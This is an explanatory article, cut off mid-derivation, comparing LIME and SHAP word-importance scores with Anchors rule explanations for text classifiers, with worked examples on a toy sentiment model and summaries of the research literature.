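# Do feature importance scores and extracted rules give consistent explanations of text classifiers, and how can they be compared?

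## What do importance scores and rules each tell you about a prediction?

A text classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort documents into predefined classes, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews, or hateful and acceptable social media posts. Given a new document, it returns a prediction, usually with a probability, but no reason for it. For a few classifiers, a person can work out the reason by reading the program. Most of the accurate ones, however, combine the words of a document through thousands or billions of numerical parameters, and reading those parameters explains little.

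A local post hoc explanation tries to give the reason for a single prediction. It is "local" because it doesn't cover the classifier as a whole, and "post hoc" because it is produced after training and leaves the model unchanged. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave a good example of why such explanations are useful. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen posts right. That accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier was relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject, but an explanation of a single prediction did. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

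LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method in that paper, gives words signed importance scores by fitting a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the document. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which bases the scores on Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They also showed that LIME and five other methods share one additive form. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replaced the scores with a rule, a short set of words that is enough to keep the prediction the same when other words change.

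Importance scores remain more common than rules. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) describes SHAP and LIME as the two most widely adopted post hoc techniques and applies them to hate speech and offensive-language classifiers in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "attribution" only for methods that divide a prediction into per-feature contributions, and "explanation" for a wider category that also includes rules.

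### How a review becomes numbers

The review "The food was good, the service was not bad" has nine words but only seven distinct ones, because "the" and "was" each occur twice. A word's multiplicity is the number of times it occurs in a document.

Simpler classifiers do not take the sentence itself as input. They take a list of numbers, one for every word in a vocabulary, and a popular recipe for those numbers is TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency). In the form that Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, use for their analysis, the entry for word $j$ in document $z$ is

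$$\varphi(z)_j = m_j \, v_j, \qquad v_j = \log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1.$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of times the word appears in the document, $N$ is the number of documents in the reference corpus, and $N_j$ is the number of those that contain the word. The factor $v_j$ is larger for rarer words.

Suppose the corpus holds 999 reviews, and that "the" occurs in all of them, "good" in 399 and "bad" in 99. With natural logarithms, the rarity factors are 1 for "the", 1.92 for "good" and 3.30 for "bad". Multiplying each factor by the word's count in the review (two for "the", one for each of the others) gives entries of 2, 1.92 and 3.30. These TF-IDF entries are inputs to the classifier and shouldn't be read as importance scores, since "the" has a slightly larger entry than "good". A linear classifier multiplies each entry by a learned coefficient, and Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature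 Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, take that product as the word's actual contribution. If the coefficient for "the" is near zero, the word contributes almost nothing to the prediction, however large its entry.

TF-IDF discards word order, so "The food was not good, the service was bad" gets the same numbers as the review above, which contains the same nine words. A common normalised version divides every entry by the Euclidean length of the list (the square root of the sum of squared entries). Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that deleting many words can then drastically change the divisor, and therefore the entries of the remaining words. This is a problem for both LIME and Anchors, because they probe a classifier by removing words.

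### What the user sees

Mardaoui and Garreau reproduce a typical LIME display for a Yelp review classified by a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). The display marks words with a positive influence on the prediction in orange and words with a negative influence in blue. A bar chart next to the text shows the six scores with the largest absolute values. LIME can score every distinct word in the document, but the chart is limited to six to make it easier to read. SHAP produces similar lists, but its scores also add up to the difference between the model's output for this document and a baseline output, at least when they are computed exactly.

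An anchor is sparser. Lopardo and colleagues show one for a restaurant review that calls the menu and the food great, the service not bad and the prices fine. Anchors highlights "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The precision means that if those four words stay and the others drop out at random, the prediction remains positive 97% of the time. The coverage means that 12% of the reviews in the corpus contain all four words. The display doesn't rank the words or give them signs. "Bad" is presumably included only because "not" is, but readers have to work that out themselves.

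Rules were proposed as an alternative to importance scores because a score doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. In the Anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a neural network's sentiment predictions for two sentences. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive score, which is accurate for that sentence. A reader who applied that score to the other sentence, where "not" goes with "good" and the prediction is negative, would get the prediction wrong. The anchor {not, bad} applies only when both words are present, and the prediction should then be "positive" with probability of at least 0.95, the threshold they set. If either word is missing, the anchor supports no conclusion.

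That reading slightly overstates what an anchor shows. The method estimates precision on altered copies of the one review it is explaining, so 0.97 is not a measured success rate on other people's reviews that contain the same words. A rule has a clearer boundary than a score, but its precision is still a local estimate.

A list of scores shows which words count against the prediction and roughly how much each word matters, but not which words would be enough together to produce the prediction. A rule gives one such combination, but it gives no information about the words outside it, including those the model uses.

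Even so, the two methods would highlight roughly the same words in many documents. People expect this match because both methods take the same model and the same document and highlight a few of its words. Lopardo and Garreau write that it is "tempting to think" the two subsets should roughly coincide. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) compared Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the kind of explanation that Anchors approximates. In their toy sentiment model with three key phrases, the two kinds of explanation point to the same words whenever a review contains exactly one of those phrases. They suspect that such cases have helped to hide a real difference between the two kinds.

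### A model small enough to check

Real classifiers are a poor place to look for that difference, because nobody knows for certain which words they use. Lopardo and Garreau therefore work with models that a person can check by hand, and one of them makes a convenient running example. It answers "positive" if the review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad", and "negative" otherwise:

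$$f(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \textit{good} \in z \ \text{ or } \ (\textit{not} \in z \text{ and } \textit{bad} \in z), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Apply it to "The food was good, the service was not bad", which contains all three words. The answer is positive, and it is positive twice over, since "good" would do alone and so would "not" with "bad". There are eight ways of keeping or deleting the three words. Five of them give "positive": the four that keep "good", and the one that drops "good" but keeps the other two. The remaining words of the review have no effect at all. (The model also calls "The food was not good, the service was bad" positive, for the same reasons. It is not a clever model.)

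Even though we know exactly how this classifier works, it isn't obvious which words an explanation of its prediction should list. The explanation could list only "good", because that word is enough to determine the prediction, or all three words, because the model checks for all of them. If a word counts as important only when deleting it changes the prediction, the explanation would list nothing, because deleting any single word leaves the prediction the same.

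### What "consistent" can mean

Whether two explanations of this prediction are consistent depends on what "consistent" means, and people who use explanations in their work mean several things by it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often met some form of disagreement.

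The interviewees mostly looked at the top five to ten features. For 21 of them, the set of top features was the most important information, so they counted a different set as a disagreement. Nineteen cared about the direction of a feature's effect, and one recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another. The order of the top features mattered to 18, and 16 also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost nobody compared the raw scores. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said the values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a probability.

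These answers compare one scoring method with another, and several of the tests no longer apply when a list of scores is compared with a rule. The words in an anchor have no order, so there is no ranking to compare. They also have no signs. The anchor {not, bad} supports "positive" as a pair, but it doesn't show which direction "bad" pushes the prediction on its own. We can still check whether the two explanations name the same words, but the result depends on how many of the top-scoring words we count. Suppose a scoring method put "good" first in the running example, with "not" and "bad" some way behind, and a rule consisted of "good" alone. A comparison using only the top word would find perfect agreement, but if it used the top three, two of them would be missing from the rule.

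Two explanations can also be consistent in a looser sense that may matter more, where they name different words but support compatible conclusions about the model. In the running example, "the word 'good' is enough for this prediction" and "the model responds to 'good', 'not' and 'bad'" are both true, and a user who believed both would understand the classifier better than one who believed only one of them. Camburu and colleagues point out that even a trivial model can have two correct explanations for one prediction, and they complain that much of the literature seems to assume there is only one. A mismatch in words is therefore weak evidence that one of the methods has failed, but fairly strong evidence that a user who saw only one explanation would understand the model incompletely.

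"Consistency" also has other technical meanings. Lundberg and Lee call a scoring method consistent if a word's score never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other words are present. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, defines consistency as the stability of LIME over repeated runs on the same input. A method could meet either definition and still highlight different words than an anchor does.

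### Different methods, different runs, different models

Repeated runs can differ because most of these methods rely on random sampling. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs of LIME on one case from a tabular medical dataset. Each run selected five features, but only three features appeared in every run. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP twice on the same credit model and the same refused applicant. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the other.

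Changing the model can change the explanation even when the predictions stay the same. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of a language model for each text classification task, differing only in the random seed. They compared explanations only for copies with equivalent accuracy, on texts that those copies all classified the same way. Their explanation method was deterministic, so any variation had to come from the models. When a first name marked each of the two classes, the explanations were almost identical across models. When one class had no marker word of its own, the average correlation with the mean explanation fell to about 0.7 for that class. Explanations can differ more between models of different types. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found that on 24 tabular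 datasets, 35.4% of pairs of models with identical predictions had SHAP rankings that correlated below 0.5.

The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) notes that a person looking at an unstable explanation cannot tell whether the instability comes from the explainer or from the model. A fair comparison of scores with rules therefore has to hold the model and the document fixed and average out the sampling. Lopardo and Garreau do this, and most of their figures report averages over 100 runs of each method on one fixed classifier. If LIME and Anchors still disagree after this averaging, the disagreement is not due to an unlucky run. Using more altered copies of the document also makes LIME more stable. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that its scores settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, although their bound requires an impractical number for long documents.

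## How do LIME and Shapley values score words?

LIME and SHAP both score a word by comparing the classifier's output on copies of the document that contain the word with its output on copies that don't. They differ in how much weight they give each copy, and software packages differ in what they replace a removed word with. Those two choices, together with the model and the document, determine the scores.

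### LIME, step by step

The review in the running example, "The food was good, the service was not bad", has seven distinct words. To make one perturbation (an altered copy of the document), LIME first draws the number of words to delete, from one to seven with equal probability. It then picks that many distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. If it draws two and picks "the" and "bad", the copy reads "food was good, service was not". The LIME package makes 5,000 copies by default, according to its documentation.

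LIME runs the classifier on every copy and records the output, which for most classifiers is the probability of the class being explained. LIME also works with the toy model in the running example, which returns only 0 or 1.

Copies that have lost few words count for more. LIME represents each copy as a list of ones and zeros, one entry per distinct word, and measures the cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two lists) from the original, whose list is all ones. Mardaoui and Garreau show that this distance depends only on how many words are missing. If $s$ of $d$ distinct words are gone, the copy gets the weight

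$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls as more words are removed. Its default value is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the code because the code multiplies the distance by 100. For the seven-word review, a copy missing one word gets a weight of 0.96, a copy missing three gets 0.62, and a copy missing six gets 0.05.

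The last step fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier on these copies. LIME uses a linear one and picks the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 ,$$

where $y_i$ is the classifier's output on copy $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if word $j$ is still in that copy and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the importance score of word $j$. The second term is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Its default strength is $\lambda = 1$, which Mardaoui and Garreau treat as negligible next to 5,000 copies of a document with a few dozen distinct words.

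LIME then shortens the list of words, by default to ten. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues chose the words with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted the surrogate using only those words. They could explain a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a 2016 laptop. Zia and Malik say LIME remains popular partly because it is faster than exact SHAP.

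Other libraries implement LIME somewhat differently. ELI5 uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight unless the user sets a bandwidth. Interpreto makes only 100 copies by default and perturbs each word with probability 0.5, so nearly all copies of a long document lose about half their words. DIANNA's *lime_text* wrapper treats each occurrence of a word separately by default. Two people who report "LIME scores" for the same prediction may therefore have run rather different procedures.

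### What the scores converge to

LIME's scores settle around fixed values that depend only on the model, the document and the bandwidth $\nu$. Mardaoui and Garreau prove this for any model with bounded output, but the number of copies their proof requires grows with the ninth power of $d$ and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default bandwidth, the exponential factor alone is about $10^{69}$.

Their experiments give better evidence that 5,000 copies are enough. They ran LIME 100 times per setting on Yelp reviews with 29 to 52 distinct words, and the scores clustered around the calculated limits. With 50 copies, the scores varied widely from run to run.

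The limit is also linear in the model. If a classifier's output is the sum of two simpler functions $f$ and $g$, its scores are the sums of the scores for $f$ and $g$:

$$\beta^{f+g} = \beta^{f} + \beta^{g}.$$

This makes small decision trees easy to analyse. A tree that checks for words is a sum of products of indicators, which are 1 if a word is present and 0 if it isn't, so we only need to know what LIME does with one product.

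Take a model that returns 1 if $p$ particular words are all present, and 0 otherwise. Because LIME draws the number of deletions evenly, $p$ given words survive together in about $1/(p+1)$ of the copies of a long document. A single word survives in about half of them, and a pair in about a third. (Independent coin flips for each word would keep a pair together only a quarter of the time.) When the bandwidth is large, all copies count almost equally, and Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for the score of word $j$ reduces to

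$$\beta_j \approx 6\,\Big( \mathbb{E}[f z_j] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}[f z_k] \Big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[f z_j]$ is the model's average output over all copies, counting copies without word $j$ as zero. If $j$ is one of the $p$ words, that average is the chance that all $p$ survive, about $1/(p+1)$. For any other word, $p+1$ words have to survive, so the average is about $1/(p+2)$. Nearly all the words in a long document are of this other kind, so the sum in the formula is also close to $1/(p+2)$. Each of the $p$ words therefore gets

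$$\beta_j \approx 6\left(\frac{1}{p+1} - \frac{1}{p+2}\right) = \frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)},$$

and the others get approximately zero. That comes to 1 for a model that looks for a single word, 0.5 each for two words and 0.3 each for three.

For a linear classifier on normalised TF-IDF entries, Mardaoui and Garreau find that LIME gives each word a score of about 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF entry in the document. The constant is the same for every word, so the scores rank the words in the same order as their actual contributions. Without the normalisation, the constant would be exactly 1. With it, deleting words shrinks the divisor and so enlarges the entries of the words that remain, which raises the constant above 1. The value 1.36 assumes a large bandwidth and a document in which no single word dominates the TF-IDF list. It also fitted their experiments at the default bandwidth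 very well, but at a bandwidth of 0.05 it overestimated the size of the scores.

### LIME on the running example

Written with indicators, the running model ("good", or "not" together with "bad") is

$$f = \textit{good} + \textit{not}\cdot\textit{bad} - \textit{good}\cdot\textit{not}\cdot\textit{bad}.$$

The subtraction stops a review with all three words from counting twice. By linearity, a word's Shapley value is the sum of its values for each term. "Good" gets 1 from the first term and loses 0.3 from the last, for a total of 0.7. "Not" and "bad" each get 0.5 from the middle term and lose 0.3 from the last, for a total of 0.2 each.

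These scores are calculated from the theorem for a long document and a large bandwidth, not measured by running LIME. Mardaoui and Garreau did run LIME on a model of the same form, which tested for either "food" or both "about" and "everything". The scores again clustered around the calculated values, and "food", which met the condition on its own, scored higher than the other two words.

The review is short, so the approximation for long documents needs checking. With all seven words and a very large bandwidth, the exact formula gives 0.72 to "good", 0.22 each to "not" and "bad", and 0.02 each to "the", "food", "was" and "service", which the model never uses. Mardaoui and Garreau note that they could not prove that LIME for text ignores unused words, although LIME for tables provably does. This example shows that LIME for text doesn't quite ignore them, at least in a very short document.

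### How much the bandwidth matters

At the default bandwidth, the same seven-word calculation gives 0.55 to "good" and 0.23 each to "not" and "bad". The ranking stays the same, but "good" falls from more than three times the score of "not" to about 2.4 times. Neither ratio is more correct. A smaller bandwidth makes the surrogate fit copies close to the full review, where deleting "good" often changes nothing because "not" and "bad" are still there.

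The bandwidth can also change a score's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, with the same model and review. A user who kept the default would therefore see "came" as evidence for the prediction, while a user who chose a smaller bandwidth, near 0.1, would see it as evidence against.

The bandwidth matters less for some explanations. For the small decision tree, bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35 changed the scores only slightly and kept the words in the same order. But Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. It seems sensible to distrust the sign of a small LIME score unless it stays the same across a few bandwidths. More copies won't help, since they only bring the scores closer to the limit for the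 chosen bandwidth.

### The Shapley formula

For a text classifier, the players in the Shapley formula are the words, and the payoff they divide is the model's output. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ words. The bracket is the change in output when word $j$ joins the words in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before $j$ when all the words arrive in random order. A word's Shapley value is therefore its average contribution over all orders of arrival.

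In the running example, the four unused words never change the output, so only the order in which we add "good", "not" and "bad" matters. In each of the six possible orders, one word switches the output from 0 to 1. "Good" does this in the four orders where it isn't last. "Bad" does it in the order "not", "bad", "good", and "not" does it in the order "bad", "not", "good". Each word's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it switches the output, which is 2/3 for "good" and 1/6 each for "not" and "bad".

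The product form of the model gives the same answer. A product of $p$ indicators becomes 1 only when the last of its words is added, and each word is equally likely to be last, so each gets $1/p$. "Good" therefore gets $1 - 1/3$, and the other two words each get $1/2 - 1/3$. LIME's limiting scores equal these shares for products of one or two words but are lower for products of three or more. LIME gives each word 0.3 in a product of three, where the Shapley value is 0.33, and about 0.14 in a product of five, where the Shapley value is 0.2.

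| Calculated scores | "good" | "not" | "bad" | Each unused word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, long document, large bandwidth | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | about 0 |
| LIME, seven words, default bandwidth | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Shapley values | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The words have the same ranking in all three rows. On this model, the choice between LIME and Shapley values hardly matters to someone who only wants to know which words rank highest.

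Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the consistency property described earlier, missingness, and local accuracy. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero. Local accuracy requires the baseline output and the scores to add up to the model's output for the document. LIME doesn't guarantee local accuracy: in the seven-word calculation at the default bandwidth, the surrogate's intercept and scores add up to 1.19, although the model's output for the review is 1. The Shapley values and the baseline of 0 for an empty review add up to exactly 1. Whether users need these properties in an explanation is disputed.

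### KernelSHAP: Shapley values by regression

The Shapley formula needs the model's output for every subset of the words. This is easy to calculate for seven words, which have 128 subsets, but thirty words have more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at roughly 20 features.

Lundberg and Lee's way around this was to notice that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses different weights and drops the penalty. They called the resulting method KernelSHAP. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $d$ words gets the weight

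$$\pi_{\text{Shapley}} = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

The table below shows how LIME and KernelSHAP differ in the total weight they give to copies of each size. LIME draws every size equally often, so its weight per copy shows the relative influence of each size. The KernelSHAP column adds up the weights of all copies of that size. The scales of the two columns are arbitrary, so only the pattern within each column matters.

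| Words kept, out of seven | LIME, default bandwidth | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 7 | not drawn | infinite |

LIME gives most of the weight to nearly complete copies of the document. KernelSHAP gives the same weight to a review with one word left as to a review with one word missing. KernelSHAP is "local" in that it uses only words from this document, but it does not give more weight to copies that resemble the document.

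Because of the infinite weights, the surrogate has to match the model exactly on the empty review and the full one. Software can enforce this as a constraint or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes, replace infinity with a large constant such as one million.

The regression for the running example is small enough to solve by hand, since $d = 3$ once the unused words are left out. The output for the empty review fixes the intercept at 0, and the output for the full review makes the three scores sum to 1. "Not" and "bad" play the same role, so they share a score $b$, and "good" gets $1 - 2b$. The six remaining copies have equal weight, and their squared errors add up to $12b^2 - 4b + 1$. The minimum is at $b = 1/6$, which gives the Shapley values again.

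For longer documents, KernelSHAP samples only some of the subsets, so its scores are estimates that approach the true Shapley values as the sample grows. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a precursor of the SHAP paper, found this kind of regression much more accurate than averaging over a sample of arrival orders in tests on two decision trees, one over 10 features and one that used 3 of 100. It also found that reasonable weightings can give different scores, since the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects among features quite differently from LIME's. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) adds that several weightings, including the one that gives Shapley values, lead to coefficients with a recognised meaning of their own.

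Scores labelled "SHAP" can come from algorithms other than KernelSHAP. The text classification example in SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* uses the Partition explainer.

### What counts as an absent word

Both methods need the model's output for a document with some words missing, but a classifier only accepts complete inputs. Someone therefore has to choose what replaces the missing words before either method can compute a score.

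LIME deletes the word by default. If the classifier uses word order, the LIME documentation recommends a setting that replaces individual occurrences of a word with a meaningless filler word, so the rest of the text stays in position. ferret, a library built on the official LIME code, masks words by default. SHAP replaces a missing piece of text with the mask symbol of the model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into units), or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has no mask symbol. It can also collapse a run of missing pieces into a single mask. These options are all equivalent for the running model, because it checks only for three particular words. There is no reason to expect them to give the same scores for a neural network that processes whole sentences.

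This choice can change the scores even for the running model. Suppose a missing word counts as present only if it appears in another review, the reference, which contains "not" but neither "good" nor "bad". "Not" is then present in every copy, so adding it never changes the output, and its Shapley value is 0. Either "good" or "bad" is enough to turn the output positive, so each gets 1/2. The model, the review and the formula are the same as before, but "good" no longer scores higher than "bad", and "not" no longer gets any credit. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with a product of two features, where changing the reference gives all the credit to one feature instead of splitting it evenly.

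Sarpong and Commey distinguish two broader definitions used throughout the literature on Shapley values. One replaces the removed features with values from reference data, regardless of the features that remain. The other averages the model's output over inputs that share the remaining features. The two agree only if the features are statistically independent. Words in a review are not independent, since a review that contains "waiter" is more likely than average to contain "table". Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley scores say which definition they used.

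Removing words can also make the classifier misinterpret the words that remain. Camburu and colleagues describe a toy model that scores only the smell of a beer and links each sentiment word to the nearest aspect. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it uses "peculiar" and "smell". Yet "Tastes" gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar" (−0.13), because the model links "horrible" to the smell when "Tastes" is missing. The score is a correct average over the altered copies, but it reflects an error that the model doesn't make on the original review.

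*LIME-LLM* (2026) raises the same concern about trained classifiers. Deletion turns "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and a model trained on natural sentences may respond unreliably to such fragments. To avoid this, *LIME-LLM* has a language model write fluent alternatives. That probably makes the classifier's outputs more trustworthy, but it also changes what the score measures, because the original word is now compared with whatever the language model wrote instead.

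## How does Anchors find a rule?

Anchors uses altered copies of a document to look for the shortest set of words with a precision of at least 0.95. LIME and SHAP also use altered copies, but to divide the prediction among the document's words.

### Precision and coverage

Take a classifier $f$, a review $\xi$ and a set $A$ of words from that review. If $x$ is a random perturbation that keeps every word in $A$, the precision of $A$ is

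$$\mathrm{Prec}(A) = \mathbb{P}_A\big(f(x) = f(\xi)\big).$$

In the running example, each word outside the rule has an even chance of staying. With no rule, the prediction stays positive with probability 0.625, because five of the eight combinations of "good", "not" and "bad" are positive. The rules {not} and {bad} each raise this to 0.75, while {good} and {not, bad} each raise it to 1. At the usual threshold of 0.95, {good} is the only one-word rule that passes.

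Coverage has two definitions in this literature. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as the probability that a random perturbation of the document satisfies the rule. Lopardo and colleagues define it as the share of documents in a corpus that match the rule, such as 12% for {great, not, bad, fine}. The terms coverage and precision originally described people. *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), defined coverage as how often people think they can predict a model's behaviour, and precision as how accurate they are when they do.

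The 2018 paper asks for the rule with the largest coverage among those that reach the required precision. The default software, as Lopardo and colleagues describe it, solves a slightly different problem:

$$\text{minimise } |A| \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{Prec}(A) \ge 0.95,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of word occurrences in the rule. Coverage over a corpus takes time to compute, and often there is no corpus at hand when someone wants an explanation. Length is usually a good substitute, since adding a word to a rule can never make it apply to more documents. But a short rule can still have low coverage: {superb} might apply to fewer reviews than {was, good}. With coverage over perturbations, and an even chance of keeping each word, the substitution is exact. A rule with $k$ word occurrences then has coverage $2^{-k}$, so the shortest rule is always the one with the largest coverage.

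### How the copies lose words

To estimate a rule's precision, Anchors copies the document many times and replaces some of the words outside the rule with the token "UNK". For each word outside the rule, the code randomly draws the number of copies in which to replace it, then picks those copies at random. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for every word occurrence outside the rule, separately in every copy. A TF-IDF vocabulary normally doesn't include "UNK", so replacing a word has the same effect on a TF-IDF classifier as deleting it.

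LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, whereas Anchors can remove one "the" from the example review and keep the other. Anchors therefore rarely removes every occurrence of a word that appears many times, and this alone can keep the word out of the rule.

The number of missing words also differs. LIME favours nearly complete copies, while Anchors' coin flips almost always remove about half the words. The Yelp reviews that Lopardo and colleagues used average 133 words, and a copy of a review that long loses between 55 and 78 words roughly 95% of the time. For long documents, precision therefore measures how the classifier behaves on text with about half its words missing, and hardly any of the copies resemble the original.

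The original paper by Ribeiro and colleagues describes a different procedure, which replaces missing words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones, so that the copies remain coherent sentences. Lopardo and colleagues found that the official release, as of February 2023, didn't include this option. It used "UNK" by default and offered replacement by the language model BERT as an alternative. The examples in the original paper therefore come from different perturbations than the rules most users get.

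### Searching without trying every rule

The nine-word example review has 511 possible rules, and a 133-word review has about $10^{40}$. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid testing them all by building rules one word at a time. The search starts with an empty rule, tries adding each word, keeps the most precise candidates and extends those in the next round.

Finding the most precise candidates takes the most computation, because every sample requires a call to the classifier. The paper treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to find the best one in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each perturbation is a play that pays out if the prediction stays the same. The KL-LUCB algorithm maintains a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. To find the single best candidate, it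 repeatedly samples two: the one with the highest estimate and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper limit. It stops when the second candidate's upper limit is no more than a set tolerance above the first's lower limit.

The paper sets the tolerance to 0.1 and the permitted chance of error to 5%, so the selected candidate may be up to 0.1 less precise than the best one available. Before accepting a rule, the algorithm keeps sampling until the samples show with confidence whether the rule's precision is above or below the threshold. An accepted rule therefore very probably has the required precision, but it may not be the best rule of its length.

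The full method is a beam search that keeps the ten best candidates in each round, because keeping only one would make an early mistake irreversible. Among the rules that pass, it returns the one with the largest coverage. The documentation for Alibi, a software toolbox that includes Anchors, describes the same final choice.

The search always ends, because the whole document is a rule with precision 1. *ReasonX* (2026) compares Anchors with another rule method on tabular data and notes that Anchors returns one rule for every input. In that comparison, raising the required precision made the Anchors rules longer and reduced their coverage. Rules can become very long when the model is unsure. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a person whom an income classifier placed in the high-income class with a probability of only 0.57. The anchor for this person has nine conditions, and the data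 has twelve attributes. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such a case.

This sampling is slow on a large model. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) measured an average of 513 seconds per explanation for a sentiment classifier based on Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, compared with 32 seconds for a random forest on the same task. They cut the time for Llama to 59 seconds by storing partly built rules and adapting them to similar new inputs, but the average rule grew from 4.34 to 5.39 words. The faster version's rules can also depend on which documents the user explained earlier.

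### The exhaustive version

The approximate search is hard to analyse, so Lopardo and colleagues study a version that considers every possible rule. This version keeps the rules with a precision of at least 0.95, narrows them to the shortest, and picks the most precise of those, choosing at random if several are tied. The default tool does not select for precision among equally short rules.

They compared the two versions by Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical sets of words and 0 for sets with no words in common. The similarity was 1.00 on two kinds of simple rule-based model. On logistic models, it was 0.90 for short restaurant reviews (11 words on average) and 0.71 for Yelp reviews. The exhaustive version therefore approximates the tool well on short texts and less well on long ones. It is too slow to replace the tool in practice, since the comparison took about half an hour on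 the restaurant reviews and more than 24 hours on Yelp.

The exhaustive version also leaves out words that the model ignores, because a shorter rule without them is equally precise. The default tool can include such words. In one test, Lopardo and colleagues set the coefficient of "indie" to zero and ran Anchors 100 times on the same review. Four of the ten most frequent anchors still contained "indie". They attribute this to the approximate search.

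### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier adds up a contribution from every word occurrence and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Each occurrence of word $j$ contributes $\lambda_j v_j$, the word's coefficient times its inverse document frequency (the rarity factor from TF-IDF). Lopardo and colleagues' main theorem is that Anchors adds words to the rule in order of $\lambda_j v_j$, largest first, until the precision reaches the threshold. Only words that favour the prediction enter the rule. The number of times a word occurs doesn't affect this order, though it does affect LIME's scores for a linear classifier.

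The proof relies on a normal approximation. Let $m_j$ be the number of times word $j$ occurs in the document, $a_j$ the number of those occurrences in the rule, and $\lambda_0$ the classifier's intercept. The occurrences in the rule always count, and each of the others counts with probability 1/2. The total score of a random copy therefore has mean and variance

$$\mu_A = \lambda_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j v_j (m_j + a_j), \qquad \sigma_A^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_j \lambda_j^2 v_j^2 (m_j - a_j).$$

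A sum of many independent terms is approximately normal, so

$$\mathrm{Prec}(A) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A}{\sigma_A}\right),$$

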